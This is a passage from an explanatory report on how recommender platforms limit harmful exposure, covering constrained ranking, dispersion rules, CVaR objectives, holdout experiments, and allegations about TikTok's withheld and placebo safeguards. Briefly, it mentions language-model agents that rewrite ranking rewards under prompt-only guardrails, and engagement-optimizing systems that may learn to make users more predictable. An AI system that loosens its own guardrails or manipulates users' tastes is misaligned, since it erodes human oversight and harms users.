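| ACT | Long-term satisfaction | A video property and the ranking of formats | Not identified | Recomputes weights regularly |
| Learned Ranking Function | Long-term satisfaction | Unnamed secondary objectives | Not identified | Updates weights during training |
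| PASTO | Watch time | Likes and shares | No | Adapts slowly while learning |
| ShareChat | Composite of growth and retention | Nothing | No | Needs new randomized data |

### Who sets ε

All these methods take the limit as given. ACT can hold a metric near ε, but someone at the company has to choose ε, and Chang and colleagues do not say who chooses it at YouTube or on what basis. Wu and colleagues tuned the corresponding settings in live experiments, which suggests that the limit depended partly on how much meeting it worsened other results.

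YouTube has published one limit that concerns harm. In an undated leaflet, it says it aims to keep views of borderline videos recommended from channels a user does not subscribe to below 0.5%. Business Today's *YouTube aims to reduce borderline content views from recommendations to below 0.5%* (2021) quotes Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, as saying the level was then under 1% of all views. YouTube warns in the leaflet that consumption may fluctuate, so the figure is a target, not a ceiling that the ranking system enforces. YouTube itself chose both the number and the definition of borderline.

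A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding it should. Companies often define a guardrail relative to the current system, for example by allowing harmful views to rise by at most 1% per launch. Each launch then becomes the baseline for the next, a problem that *AutoLR* (2026) notes in its account of automated launch reviews. If 20 launches each used the full allowance, harmful views would rise by 22%, even though every launch had passed. An absolute ε, or a comparison with the system from before the launches, would prevent this.

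Automation makes the problem more pressing. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents at YouTube that run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the human workflow. The agents can rewrite the reward that the ranking model learns from. Their guardrails are instructions in a prompt, such as not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1%, and engineers review the results.

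Some companies relax guardrails openly. *AgentX* (2026) describes the thresholds in Kuaishou's system of AI agents for recommender development as "attention signals, not absolute blocks". The system combines several business objectives into one score, so a decline in a single metric does not automatically stop a change. Severe deterioration still blocks a launch, but a change that causes moderate deterioration can pass an exception review if its benefits are large enough.

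Some flexibility makes statistical sense, because a harmless change that faces 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will trip at least one 64% of the time. But pooling the metrics turns a ceiling back into a penalty, since a large enough gain in one metric can offset a loss in another. A company could instead reduce false alarms by repeating the test or requiring stronger evidence of a decline.

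A company also chooses which metric to protect. In a lawsuit against TikTok, the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) alleges that the company strictly limits any change, including safety changes, that could reduce the time people spend on the app. If so, time spent is the guardrail, and a safety measure can launch only if it reduces that time very little. ACT would enforce that limit just as well as it would enforce a ceiling on harm.

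## Limits on repeated and cumulative exposure

ACT could not limit how many diet videos one person sees in a week, and neither can filters and demotions applied to each item separately. To prevent harm from repetition, a platform has to account for what it has already shown a user and what it will show next.

### Window rules

The simplest such limit allows at most k items with a given tag in any n consecutive positions. Suppose an app has six slots, and its ranking model puts three dieting videos (D1, D2 and D3) ahead of four videos on other topics (N1 to N4). Ranking by score alone gives D1, D2, D3, N1, N2, N3. With a limit of one dieting video in any three consecutive positions, the app shows D1, N1, N2, D2, N3, N4, and leaves out D3 because it can appear no earlier than the seventh position.

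This rule spaces the videos out but does not cap the total. Someone who watches 30 videos a day could see 10 about dieting, and someone who watches 300 could see 100. A daily cap of 10 would limit both people to the same total, but it would allow all 10 in a row. Limiting both clusters and totals therefore requires both rules. The platform also has to carry the count over from one batch of videos to the next. Otherwise the last video in one batch and the first in the next could both be about dieting.

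Both rules depend on accurate tags. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review of how platforms try to serve users' values, notes that topic classifiers are typically accurate for popular topics but often do badly on less popular ones. A window rule may therefore work well for fitness videos but miss most of an obscure extreme-dieting trend.

### Enforcing the rules in a generative ranker

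A conventional ranker scores items first and spaces out similar ones in a later step. A generative ranker picks items one at a time, so it can check every rule before each choice. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes a generative ranker that runs on all traffic in a large shopping feed and chooses among product cards, short videos, livestreams and advertisements.

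At each step, the model gives every remaining candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the system checks each candidate against rules that set a minimum and a maximum number of tagged items per window. A candidate breaks a rule in either of two cases:

- It has the tag and would take the count above the maximum.
- It lacks the tag and would leave too few positions in the window to reach the minimum.

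If a candidate breaks a mandatory rule, the system sets its score to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. For other rules, the system subtracts 0.1 from the score. This multiplies the candidate's odds by about 0.90, so an item with a 50% chance of selection would drop to 47.5%. A penalty this small spaces out items with similar scores, but it will not stop a run of items that score much higher than the alternatives.

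The team also tried rewarding the model during training for following the rules. With that method, the model broke the rules on the mix of formats 3.08% of the time and those on spacing categories 2.01%. With limits during generation instead of the reward, the rates were 0.11% and 0.30%. Predicted clicks and sales were slightly lower, but the difference was smaller than their normal day-to-day variation. The deployed system combines the two methods.

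Even mandatory rules can be violated when they interact. Suppose every three positions must include at least one advertisement and at most one livestream, and the only advertisements available are livestreams. The system may first pick a livestream that is not an advertisement and then a product card, both of which pass every check. The third item must then be an advertisement, but any available advertisement would be a second livestream. The reported violation rates also include some requests for which no selection from the available candidates could satisfy the rules.

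In a week-long live test, sales value per user was 2.63% higher than with the previous system. Both groups had the same business rules, so the difference measures the effect of the new ranker, not the effect of the rules on users. None of the rules in *OneTrans-GSR* concerns harm. The same check would work with a "weight loss" tag in place of a product category, but ByteDance's figures do not show how users would respond.

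The ranker also lowers a candidate's score more the more similar it is, on average, to the items already chosen. This needs no tags, so it could catch a run of videos on a theme nobody had labeled. However, it penalizes ten football videos as heavily as ten equally similar videos about dieting.

### Dispersion on TikTok and YouTube

Platforms have announced limits of this kind on potentially harmful themes. In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021), TikTok explained that its system would not recommend two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, which is a window rule with k = 1 and n = 2. It was also testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes such as extreme dieting or fitness, sadness and breakups, which it described as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". Spacing out or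 diluting a theme in this way is called dispersion.

TikTok was separately working to recognize when most of what a person watched covered a very narrow range of themes, such as loneliness or weight loss. A window rule alone would not detect this if the feed alternated between those two themes. The announcement gave no window lengths or thresholds for these themes, and no results.

In November 2023, YouTube announced a similar limit for teenagers in the United States, covering repeated recommendations of videos that idealize certain physical features, fitness levels or body weights. Unlike an eligibility filter, this limit still allows some recommendations of these videos.

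### Averages and the worst-off users

To know whether dispersion works, a platform has to measure how exposure varies between users. Suppose 950 of 1,000 users see no harmful items, and harmful items make up 20% of what the other 50 see. If everyone sees the same number of items, the average is 1%. It would also be 1% if every user saw one harmful item in a hundred.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, distinguishes the two cases. It is the mean exposure over a chosen worst-off share of users. In this example, it is 20% for the worst-off 5% and 10% for the worst-off 10%, because the larger group includes 50 people who saw nothing harmful. When the chosen share is all users, it equals the ordinary average.

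A limit on a percentile of exposure would be weaker than a limit on conditional value at risk. If 40 of 1,000 users saw 20% harmful items and the rest saw none, exposure at the 95th percentile would be zero, so a ceiling on that percentile would have no effect. Conditional value at risk for the worst-off 5%, which is their average exposure, would be 16%.

The measure has an equivalent formula that is easier to optimize. If x is each user's harmful share and α is the fraction of users who count as worst-off, then

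CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × average of max(0, x − t) ]

Here t is a threshold, and only users above it add to the average. In the original example, t = 0 gives 1% ÷ 0.05 = 20%. An optimizer can adjust t and the ranking together, so it doesn't have to re-sort all users after every small change.

Chance can make the worst-off group look worse than it is. Suppose each of many users sees 100 items, and every item has the same 1% chance of being harmful. The 5% of users with the highest share of harmful items would still average about 3.4%. A platform has to compare its own figure for the worst-off group with this baseline, or follow the same users into the next period, before concluding that its system concentrates harm on particular people.

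Singh and colleagues (2020) put the measure into a recommender's objective in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes how they ranked users' histories by the share of "unhealthy" items and used the mean of the worst-off group as a penalty. In simplified form, the system solves

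maximize (expected positive feedback) − λ × CVaR(share of unhealthy items)

The penalty comes only from the worst-off group, so training puts its effort into changing the sequences those users receive.

This objective can favour a feed with more harmful views in total. For example, it ranks a system in which every user sees 1.2% harmful items above the one in which 50 users see 20%, even though the first produces 20% more harmful views. The evenly spread version is worse if harm grows in proportion to the number of views, but does far less damage if harm grows with the square of that number, as in the earlier diet-video example. In Singh and colleagues' results, both the worst-off group and the average improved, so they did not have to choose between the two.

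Those results came from a simulated film recommender in which violence stood in for unhealthy content. Two later descriptions suggest a launch, but neither is good evidence of one. One calls the work a change to YouTube's recommender, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the word "deploy" for what Singh and colleagues did. In *Alex Beutel's Research*, Beutel lists the paper, which he co-wrote, under a 2020 workshop, and he notes production use for three other papers on the list but not for this one.

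### Constraints on a whole session

Reinforcement learning can also handle a ceiling in place of a penalty. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. The state is what the system knows about the user, and an action is a recommendation. Each action produces a reward, such as minutes watched, and a cost, such as a harmful view. It also changes the state, and therefore what the user will do next. The system solves

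maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ ε

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

This differs from the harm penalty on a single item because a harmless item can lead to harmful ones. Suppose a fitness video is harmless but has a 30% chance of starting a run of recommendations that brings two harmful views. The expected number of later harmful views is 0.6. At 25 minutes per harmful view, the video's penalty is 15 minutes, ignoring the discount, whereas a penalty based on the video alone would be zero.

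This constraint, like the average ceiling on a single list, protects the most exposed users only if the platform replaces the expected cost with conditional value at risk.

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework at Kuaishou. The system maximizes total watch time over a session subject to minimum levels of responses such as likes, follows and shares. The usual approach gives each constraint a weight and searches for the right weights, but each trial requires retraining the model, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints. Likes and shares are also so much rarer than watch time that a model trained on the sum of all responses learns little about them.

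The team therefore trains a separate "critic" for each response, a model that predicts how much of that response the rest of the session will bring. It then trains the "actors", the policies that choose videos, in two stages:

1. For each secondary response, it trains a policy that maximizes only that response.
2. It trains the main policy to maximize watch time while staying close to all the policies from stage one. Closeness here means a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

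With one secondary response, such as shares, the solution of the second stage is

π(a) ∝ π_share(a) × exp(A(a)/λ)

π(a) is the probability of recommending video a, π_share(a) is its probability under the policy trained for shares, and A(a) is how much watch time the video adds compared with the policy's usual choice. Suppose the sharing policy picks video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, and A(Y) is 2 units higher than A(X). With λ = 1, the main policy picks Y 65% of the time. With λ = 4, it stays closer to the sharing policy and picks Y only 29% of the time.

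Kuaishou launched the method in full, which shows that constrained reinforcement learning can run on a large video platform. But Cai and colleagues constrain interactions such as shares rather than harm. Staying close to a policy that earns many shares should keep shares up, but the second stage doesn't check whether they meet the required minimum. A small shortfall in shares does little damage, so this may be acceptable for shares but less acceptable for a limit on harmful views.

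The session also ends when the user leaves the app, so the method would not count exposure over a week even if harm replaced shares. Discounting shortens the horizon further. With γ = 0.95, the value the team used when comparing critics, an event 14 videos ahead counts about half as much as one now, and one 100 videos ahead counts less than 1% as much.

### When recommendations change tastes

Exposure can also change what people want to see. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which the platform never recommends harmful content. On each visit, the user either accepts a recommendation or rejects them all and chooses from everything available, including harmful material elsewhere.

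Let p be the probability that the user accepts a recommendation, and q the probability that a choice made independently is harmful. The platform tries to maximize clicks minus a penalty for harm:

p − λ(1 − p)q = (1 + λq)p − λq

If the user's tastes are fixed, so is q, and the right-hand side rises with p for any λ. The best policy is therefore to recommend the most clickable items. The penalty does not change this policy, because in this model the only way to reduce harm is to keep the user clicking on recommendations.

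The result changes if people's tastes shift towards what they choose. Suppose intense fitness videos are clicked 80% of the time and cookery videos 70%. At first q is 5%, but repeated exposure to fitness videos raises it to 20%. With λ = 10, the two policies compare as follows.

| Recommendations | Clicks | Harmful choices if q stays at 5% | Objective if q stays at 5% | Actual harmful choices | Actual objective |
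|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 80% | 1% | 0.70 | 4% | 0.40 |
| Cookery | 70% | 1.5% | 0.55 | 1.5% | 0.55 |

Even with a harm penalty in its objective, a system that treats tastes as fixed recommends fitness and causes more than twice as much harm as it would by recommending cookery.

Accounting for changing tastes makes the optimization much harder. A natural method is alternating optimization, which improves one part of the problem while holding the rest fixed, then switches. Chee and colleagues prove that this method can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. If it holds tastes fixed while choosing recommendations, it will return to the most clickable items each time. The researchers instead compute how a small change in the recommendations would alter the tastes users eventually settle into. In a simulation that started from real film ratings and used parental guidelines to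 define harmful films, their policies did up to 77% better than the alternatives on the combined objective.

The theorem for fixed tastes assumes that the filter is perfect. On a real platform, some harmful items reach the feed, and a penalty on those items lowers harm directly, as in the six-item example. The involvement of Meta researchers doesn't show that Meta uses the method. Still, the work establishes that a platform can cause harm by recommending only harmless items, and that a penalty may not prevent it.

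### RankAid

A different approach adjusts the limit to the person. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose RankAid, a re-ranking step for users who show signs of suicidal thinking. It changes each item's score to

max(0, r − αvρ + βvτ)

where r is the predicted relevance, v the user's current vulnerability, ρ the item's risk and τ its potential to calm or comfort, all between 0 and 1. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the boost. When v is zero, the ranking stays as it was.

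The researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a standard set of film ratings. A language model, instructed to act as a clinical psychologist, estimated each film's risk and comfort from its title, genres and synopsis. It labelled 18% of the films harmful and 48% therapeutic. With both weights at 0.2 and v at its maximum, the average harmful film loses about 0.12 points and the average therapeutic film gains about 0.10. The average harmful film would therefore still rank above the average therapeutic film if its relevance score were more than about 0.22 points higher.

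| Vulnerability v | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG measures how well the order of a list matches the user's own ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call the drop in NDCG slight and acceptable, but at maximum vulnerability it is nearly a third.

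The test shows that the formula responds to its inputs as intended, but not that RankAid would help anyone in a crisis. The researchers set v by hand, and the simulated users did not react to the films. The researchers also used the same language model's labels to rank the films and to measure the ranking's success, so any film wrongly labeled safe would count as safe in the results. RankAid doesn't track what a person has seen, so if v stays the same, the tenth bleak film gets the same penalty as the first.

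### Tested on harm or tested on users

The published methods fall into two groups, with little overlap.

| Method | What it limits | Where it has run |
|---|---|---|
| *OneTrans-GSR* | Spacing and mix of products and formats | Live, on all traffic |
| Cai and colleagues | Loss of likes, follows and shares | Live, fully launched |
| Singh and colleagues | Unhealthy items shown to the worst-off users | Simulation |
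| Chee and colleagues | Harmful choices outside the platform | Simulation from film ratings |
| Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues | Risky films shown to vulnerable users | Simulation from film ratings |

The dispersion measures at TikTok and YouTube address harm and apply to real users, but the companies' announcements gave neither a method outsiders could reproduce nor an estimate of the effect. The table therefore understates what companies do, though not what they have shown to work.

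Part of the reason is a lack of data on harm. Kuaishou sees every like within seconds, but no platform directly observes that a sequence of videos has made someone's eating disorder worse. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues used film ratings because, for privacy reasons, no public data set combines viewing histories with clinical diagnoses. Another obstacle is that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in recommendations, far longer than a typical launch test, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes. The paper also reports that companies have used reinforcement learning mainly to increase long-term engagement, and warns that such a system may learn to make users more predictable.

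The technical obstacles are smaller than this gap suggests. A rule that spaces out shopping categories can space out weight-loss videos if only its tag is changed. The reinforcement-learning methods are harder to transfer because they need a frequent, reliable signal of harm to learn from.

### Does protecting vulnerable users require sensitive data?

RankAid needs an estimate of each person's mental state. The researchers assume another system will supply it, for example by analysing what the person writes. Many people would object to a platform making such an estimate for any purpose. The company could use it for advertising, lose it in a breach or have to hand it over in a lawsuit.

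Most flags would also be false alarms, as with classifiers for rare harmful videos. If 5 of 1,000 users are in crisis, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 4 people in crisis and about 50 who are not. A wrongly flagged person might get only a blander feed for a while, but the platform would hold a false record about their mental health.

The main argument for individual assessment is that the same item affects people differently. *SafeScreen* (2026) proposes a way to screen videos for groups such as children, trauma survivors and people with dementia. It points out that content that calms one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. A single limit will therefore be too strict for some users and too loose for others.

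A platform can do a good deal to limit exposure without estimating anyone's vulnerability. A window rule applied to everyone requires only tags on the videos and a record of the last few shown. Calculating conditional value at risk requires a count of what each person has seen. *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation* describes a similar advantage when the goal is accuracy. Methods that protect named groups need attributes such as age or ethnicity, which privacy law protects and users may not disclose. Training on conditional value at risk doesn't need these attributes because it concentrates on whichever examples the model currently handles worst.

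Counting exposure raises privacy problems, because a tally of someone's weight-loss videos can suggest an eating disorder. But the platform already stores the viewing history it would use for the tally, and it could keep counts for only a few themes and delete them after a week.

A more serious weakness is that the most exposed users may not be the most vulnerable. A nutrition student might watch 200 diet videos for a course without harm, while five could be too many for someone recovering from anorexia. Users could state such needs themselves. In 2021, TikTok was developing a filter for words and hashtags, and gave the example of a person working on self-esteem who wanted to see fewer beauty tutorials. Such a filter doesn't require the platform to infer anything about a user's health, but only a few percent of users use most ranking controls, so it would miss many of the people it could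 help. YouTube's limit for teenagers applies by default and depends on age, which is less sensitive than a mental-health estimate, but it doesn't protect vulnerable adults.

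## Experiments that decide whether a limit is kept

Before launching a limit such as dispersion, a company usually tests it on a random sample of users for one or two weeks and compares them with users who keep the old ranking. Because assignment is random, the limit is the likely cause of any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would explain. The company measures the target metric, such as how many diet videos people see in a row, and guardrail metrics, such as watch time and daily active users. The limit passes if the target metric improves and the guardrail metrics fall by no more than the company tolerates.

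Suppose a company will accept a 0.5% loss of watch time to keep a limit. It could keep the limit if the test finds no statistically significant drop, or it could require the whole 95% confidence interval for the change to lie above −0.5%, which rules out a larger loss.

| Test | Change in watch time | 95% confidence interval | No significant drop | Loss above 0.5% ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
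| Large | −0.2% | −0.3% to −0.1% | Fails | Passes |
| Small | −0.4% | −1.0% to +0.2% | Passes | Fails |

Under the first rule, a harmful feature is more likely to pass if the test is imprecise, which is a serious flaw when the guardrail measures harm. Suppose a new feature raises harmful views from 0.10% to 0.15%, and reviewers rate 10,000 views from each group. They would expect about 10 harmful views in one group and 15 in the other, and the test would miss the increase about five times in six. To detect it 80% of the time, they would have to rate about 78,000 views per group. If the company instead required the test to rule out such an increase, a feature could not pass just because reviewers had rated too few views.

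After a launch, the company can keep a holdout on the old version, usually for 6 to 12 months. A holdout that lacks all of a team's changes measures their combined effect, while one that lacks a single change, which engineers call a backtest, measures the effect of that change alone. A backtest uses the same statistics as a launch test, but it withholds from a few people a limit that everyone else already has, whereas a launch test gives a few people a limit that may not work.

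### Three weeks, three months, two years

The length of a test can reverse its result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an example that YouTube's Cristos Goodrow gave in a book by John Doerr. When YouTube demoted videos that it considered trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was 0.5% lower three weeks later, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. If YouTube had decided after two weeks and tolerated a loss of only 0.3%, it would probably have dropped the demotion.

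Suppose demoting tabloid videos immediately cuts watch time per active user by 0.65%, because these videos hold people's attention, but also lowers the share of users who quit each week from 1% to 0.95%.

| Weeks since the change | Watch time per active user | Number of active users | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.65% | +0.10% | −0.55% |
| 3 | −0.65% | +0.15% | −0.50% |
| 13 | −0.65% | +0.66% | 0.00% |
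| 52 | −0.65% | +2.66% | +1.99% |

The loss is complete in the first week, while the gain grows for as long as fewer people leave.

Facebook tested removing limits instead of adding them. Its "minimal integrity holdout" was a random group of users whose ranking had fewer quality terms. After a month, they were more active by most metrics and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, had the largest effect.

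The two results agree and come from competing companies, but neither has a published margin of error. The YouTube figures come from an executive describing the company's own success, and the Facebook figures come from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Facebook also removed several terms at once, so its result does not show that each of them helped retention.

Limits on clickbait look better in longer tests, but limits on harmful videos that keep people coming back do not. Limiting those videos will probably lose more users as time passes, so the limit will look worse in a two-year test than in a two-week test.

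### Why wellbeing rarely decides a launch

General wellbeing scores seldom move enough for a typical experiment to detect, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same of satisfaction and polarization. The reason is largely arithmetic. To compare the average survey answers of two equal groups, a company needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

answers from each group. Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary between people. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

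Suppose people rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points.

| Effect in standard deviations | Effect in points | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | about 390 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 157,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | about 627,000 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of survey answers needed. If 2% of invited people complete the survey, detecting an effect of 0.01 requires nearly 16 million invitations. Effects below 0.05 are plausible for most ranking changes, and a survey with a few thousand answers will usually miss them.

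Effects on engagement can be even smaller in these units. If the standard deviation of watch time is 1.5 times its average, a 0.5% drop is only 0.0033 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 1.4 million users per group. But the platform records watch time automatically for everyone, so a large company can easily reach that number.

This difference puts limits at a disadvantage. Suppose a limit lowers watch time by 0.5% and raises wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations, and the company tests it on 1.4 million users per group and gets 6,300 survey answers from each. The test has an 80% chance of detecting the drop in watch time but only an 8% chance of detecting the gain in wellbeing. The most likely result is a statistically significant loss in watch time and no significant gain in wellbeing.

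An effect too small to detect can still matter. An average gain of 0.02 points across a billion users equals, in total, a gain of one point each for 20 million people. A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few users. If a limit raises wellbeing by one point for 1% of users and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by 0.01 points, and the test needs 627,000 answers per group to detect it. A test on only the affected 1% needs 63 answers per group, because the effect among them is half a standard deviation.

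A company can therefore learn much more by surveying the people a limit is meant to protect. It has to choose them using data from before the experiment, such as the themes they watched in the previous month. If it chose people whose feeds were narrow during the test, the limit would have changed who qualified, and the two groups would not be comparable.

A limit may also pass because it does very little. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) describes tests of a TikTok tool that prompted users after 60 minutes a day. Average daily use fell from around 108.5 minutes to 107. According to the complaint in a state lawsuit, TikTok did not revisit the issue. A project manager had described the tool's real goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", which it could achieve without changing how long anyone used the app. An experiment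 that uses time spent as a guardrail also favours time limits that people ignore.

### The safeguard TikTok withheld

On 4 August 2026, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that TikTok had run a backtest on its measures against repetitive, potentially harmful recommendations. The article, which the newsletter post *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces, relies on a confidential 14-page review that members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. The review became known through litigation and remains under court seal.

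TikTok announced tests of these measures in December 2021, and by early 2022 it had given them to 90% of American users. It kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a control group. The same people could stay in that group for six months or a year. The review calls the decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to tell how the measures affected the number of daily active users.

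One person in the control group was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being selected for the test. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos it had served to the account in the last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as mental-health struggles or sadness over a breakup but did not break its rules, and almost 10% broke them. TikTok wrote in the review that its preventive measures "did not take effect on this user by design".

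The review shows that the control group included minors. It also suggests that the experiment had no working check for accounts whose feeds had become dominated by such themes, since TikTok examined this account only after Bloomberg asked about it, more than a year later. None of this establishes that the missing safeguard contributed to the death, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the person with the safeguard on. TikTok has told Congress that it does not believe use of its platform has caused suicides.

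TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine check on whether safety changes were working as intended. A backtest can measure both safety and engagement, but measuring each requires a very different number of people. If the safeguard halved the share of users with extremely narrow feeds, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, comparing a control group of about 31,000 people with everyone else would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. TikTok's control group was nearly 500 times as large.

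If 60% of users open the app on a given day, a 10% holdout can detect a change in daily active users of about 0.04 percentage points, and a 1% holdout can detect a change of about 0.11 points. The size of TikTok's group is therefore better suited to measuring small changes in engagement than to checking a safeguard. A much rarer harm could justify a larger group, but detecting a 50% reduction in a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users would take about 3.1 million people, still a fifth of the number TikTok used.

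The 2023 review recommended reducing the control group to less than 1% of users and the time each person spent in it to seven days. An update in the same document warned that even a group one-tenth the size left at least 1.8 million American users without the protection. A former leader of a trust and safety team, who had not known about the experiment, told Bloomberg that such tests are common in the industry. He thought this one's control group was much too large, and that TikTok should have excluded minors and dangerous material such as suicide videos. The company said it had since refined how it runs such tests, but did not describe the changes.

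The proposed seven-day limit greatly reduces how long any one person goes without protection, but a seven-day test cannot detect a benefit that takes three months to appear, as one did on YouTube. Evidence that a safeguard improves retention would be a strong argument for it inside a company, but collecting that evidence requires leaving people without the safeguard for longer.

TikTok and its critics also disagree about the baseline. Carville (2026) writes in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that the company switched the safeguard off for the control group. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that some traffic in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience". TikTok denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. New York's attorney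 general, Letitia James, alleges that the company gave them an experience it had made "less safe by design".

TikTok compares what the control group had with the app as it was before the change, while New York compares it with the app that the other 90% of users had. If the safeguard worked, people in the control group were less protected than everyone else, whether TikTok had switched it off for them or never switched it on. TikTok's denial would be true under New York's comparison only if the safeguard did nothing useful.

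### Controls that did nothing

New York's lawsuit also describes a second kind of experiment. According to allegations that a court unsealed on 7 October 2026, TikTok gave some users a version of "Algo Refresh" that did not work. TikTok had designed the tool to reset recommendations for people who wanted to escape unwanted or potentially harmful videos. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company allegedly ran these tests repeatedly in 2023 on thousands of users, including teenagers and children. They believed they had turned the feature on, but their feeds did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working version to measure the feature's effect on time in the app and advertising revenue.

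According to the complaint, a TikTok product manager for digital wellbeing objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". New York also alleges that TikTok misled people about the working version, which changed recommendations only temporarily. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations in court. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work in the real world.

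People who press a reset button are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the button with the reasons for pressing it. Randomly giving the people who press it either a real reset or a placebo avoids this. It also separates the effect of new recommendations from the effect of believing that something has changed.

But a company can get most of this information without deceiving anyone. It could randomly choose which users see the button. If 2% of users would press it, the average effect across the whole group is a fiftieth as large as the effect on those who press it, so the test needs 2,500 times as many users as the placebo design. That is feasible for a large platform but not for a small one. The company could also tell a random half of those who press the button that their reset will begin in a week, and compare the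 two halves until then. This delays help for people who asked for it, but they know that their feed has not changed and can stop using the app or block videos themselves.

### When to withhold a safeguard

Holdouts are useful because a company can learn little by comparing results before and after a safeguard launches. Viewing of harmful videos may also change because of the news, the supply of videos or the audience, which is one reason YouTube's 70% fall in recommended viewing of borderline videos is hard to interpret. A safeguard can also backfire, for example if people respond to a gentler feed by searching for the material it leaves out. Without a control group, a company might keep a harmful safeguard for years or drop a useful one because engagement happened to fall after it launched.

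A company can test part of a safeguard's effect without withholding it from real people. It can rerun past requests with and without the safeguard and count how many narrow feeds the safeguard would have broken up, and it can do the same with automated test accounts. But these methods don't show how people would respond to the changed feed. To learn that, the company needs a randomized comparison, in which some people go without the safeguard at least temporarily.

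In a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) about TikTok's safeguard experiment, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal concede that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". They object that TikTok appeared intent on finding out whether the safeguard would reduce engagement, included minors in the experiment, and did not disclose the control group when it announced its tests. They ask the company whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, what evidence it already had that repeated exposure could harm people, and what it had learned about the safeguard's effectiveness.

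A wrongful-death complaint filed in Delaware in July 2026 compares tests of this kind to relaxing the seat-belt standards for children's car seats to see whether more seats sell. The analogy depends on the safeguard being known to work, as seat belts are, whereas a holdout is run partly to find out whether it does. Yet TikTok was confident enough in its measures to give them to 90% of American users. As a company becomes more confident that a safeguard works, it can learn less about safety by withholding it, and withholding it becomes harder to justify.

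Experimenting only on volunteers would remove the objection that users had not consented. The experiment that demoted polarizing posts on X did this. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the result may not apply to everyone, but the comparison between the volunteers randomly assigned to each group is still fair. A company could likewise recruit adults for a holdout and exclude minors. It would then have weaker evidence about minors, who most worry parents and regulators, although it could still test on them whether one version of a safeguard works better than another.

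A company can use a stopping rule to end the whole experiment once the benefit is clear, provided it decides in advance when to check the data and how strong the evidence must be. Checking five times at the usual 5% significance level would raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. The company can also set a stopping rule for each participant, turning on the safeguard once, for example, half of their recent videos concern self-harm or extreme dieting. It can still measure harm by counting the people who reach that threshold.

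In the earlier example, where the safeguard halves the number of people with extremely narrow feeds, withholding it from 15 million people leaves about 7,500 more of them with such feeds. Withholding it from 31,000 leaves about 16 more. The smaller holdout is enough to tell whether the safeguard works, but it could detect only changes in daily active users of about 0.8 percentage points or more. A company that used the smaller holdout would have to decide whether to keep the safeguard without knowing precisely how much it reduced engagement.

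## What outside audits have found

Researchers outside a platform cannot randomly apply a limit to some users and not others, as the platform can, so they have to judge from the recommendations users see whether the limit has any effect. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also provides for examination from inside the company, by requiring the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

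| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
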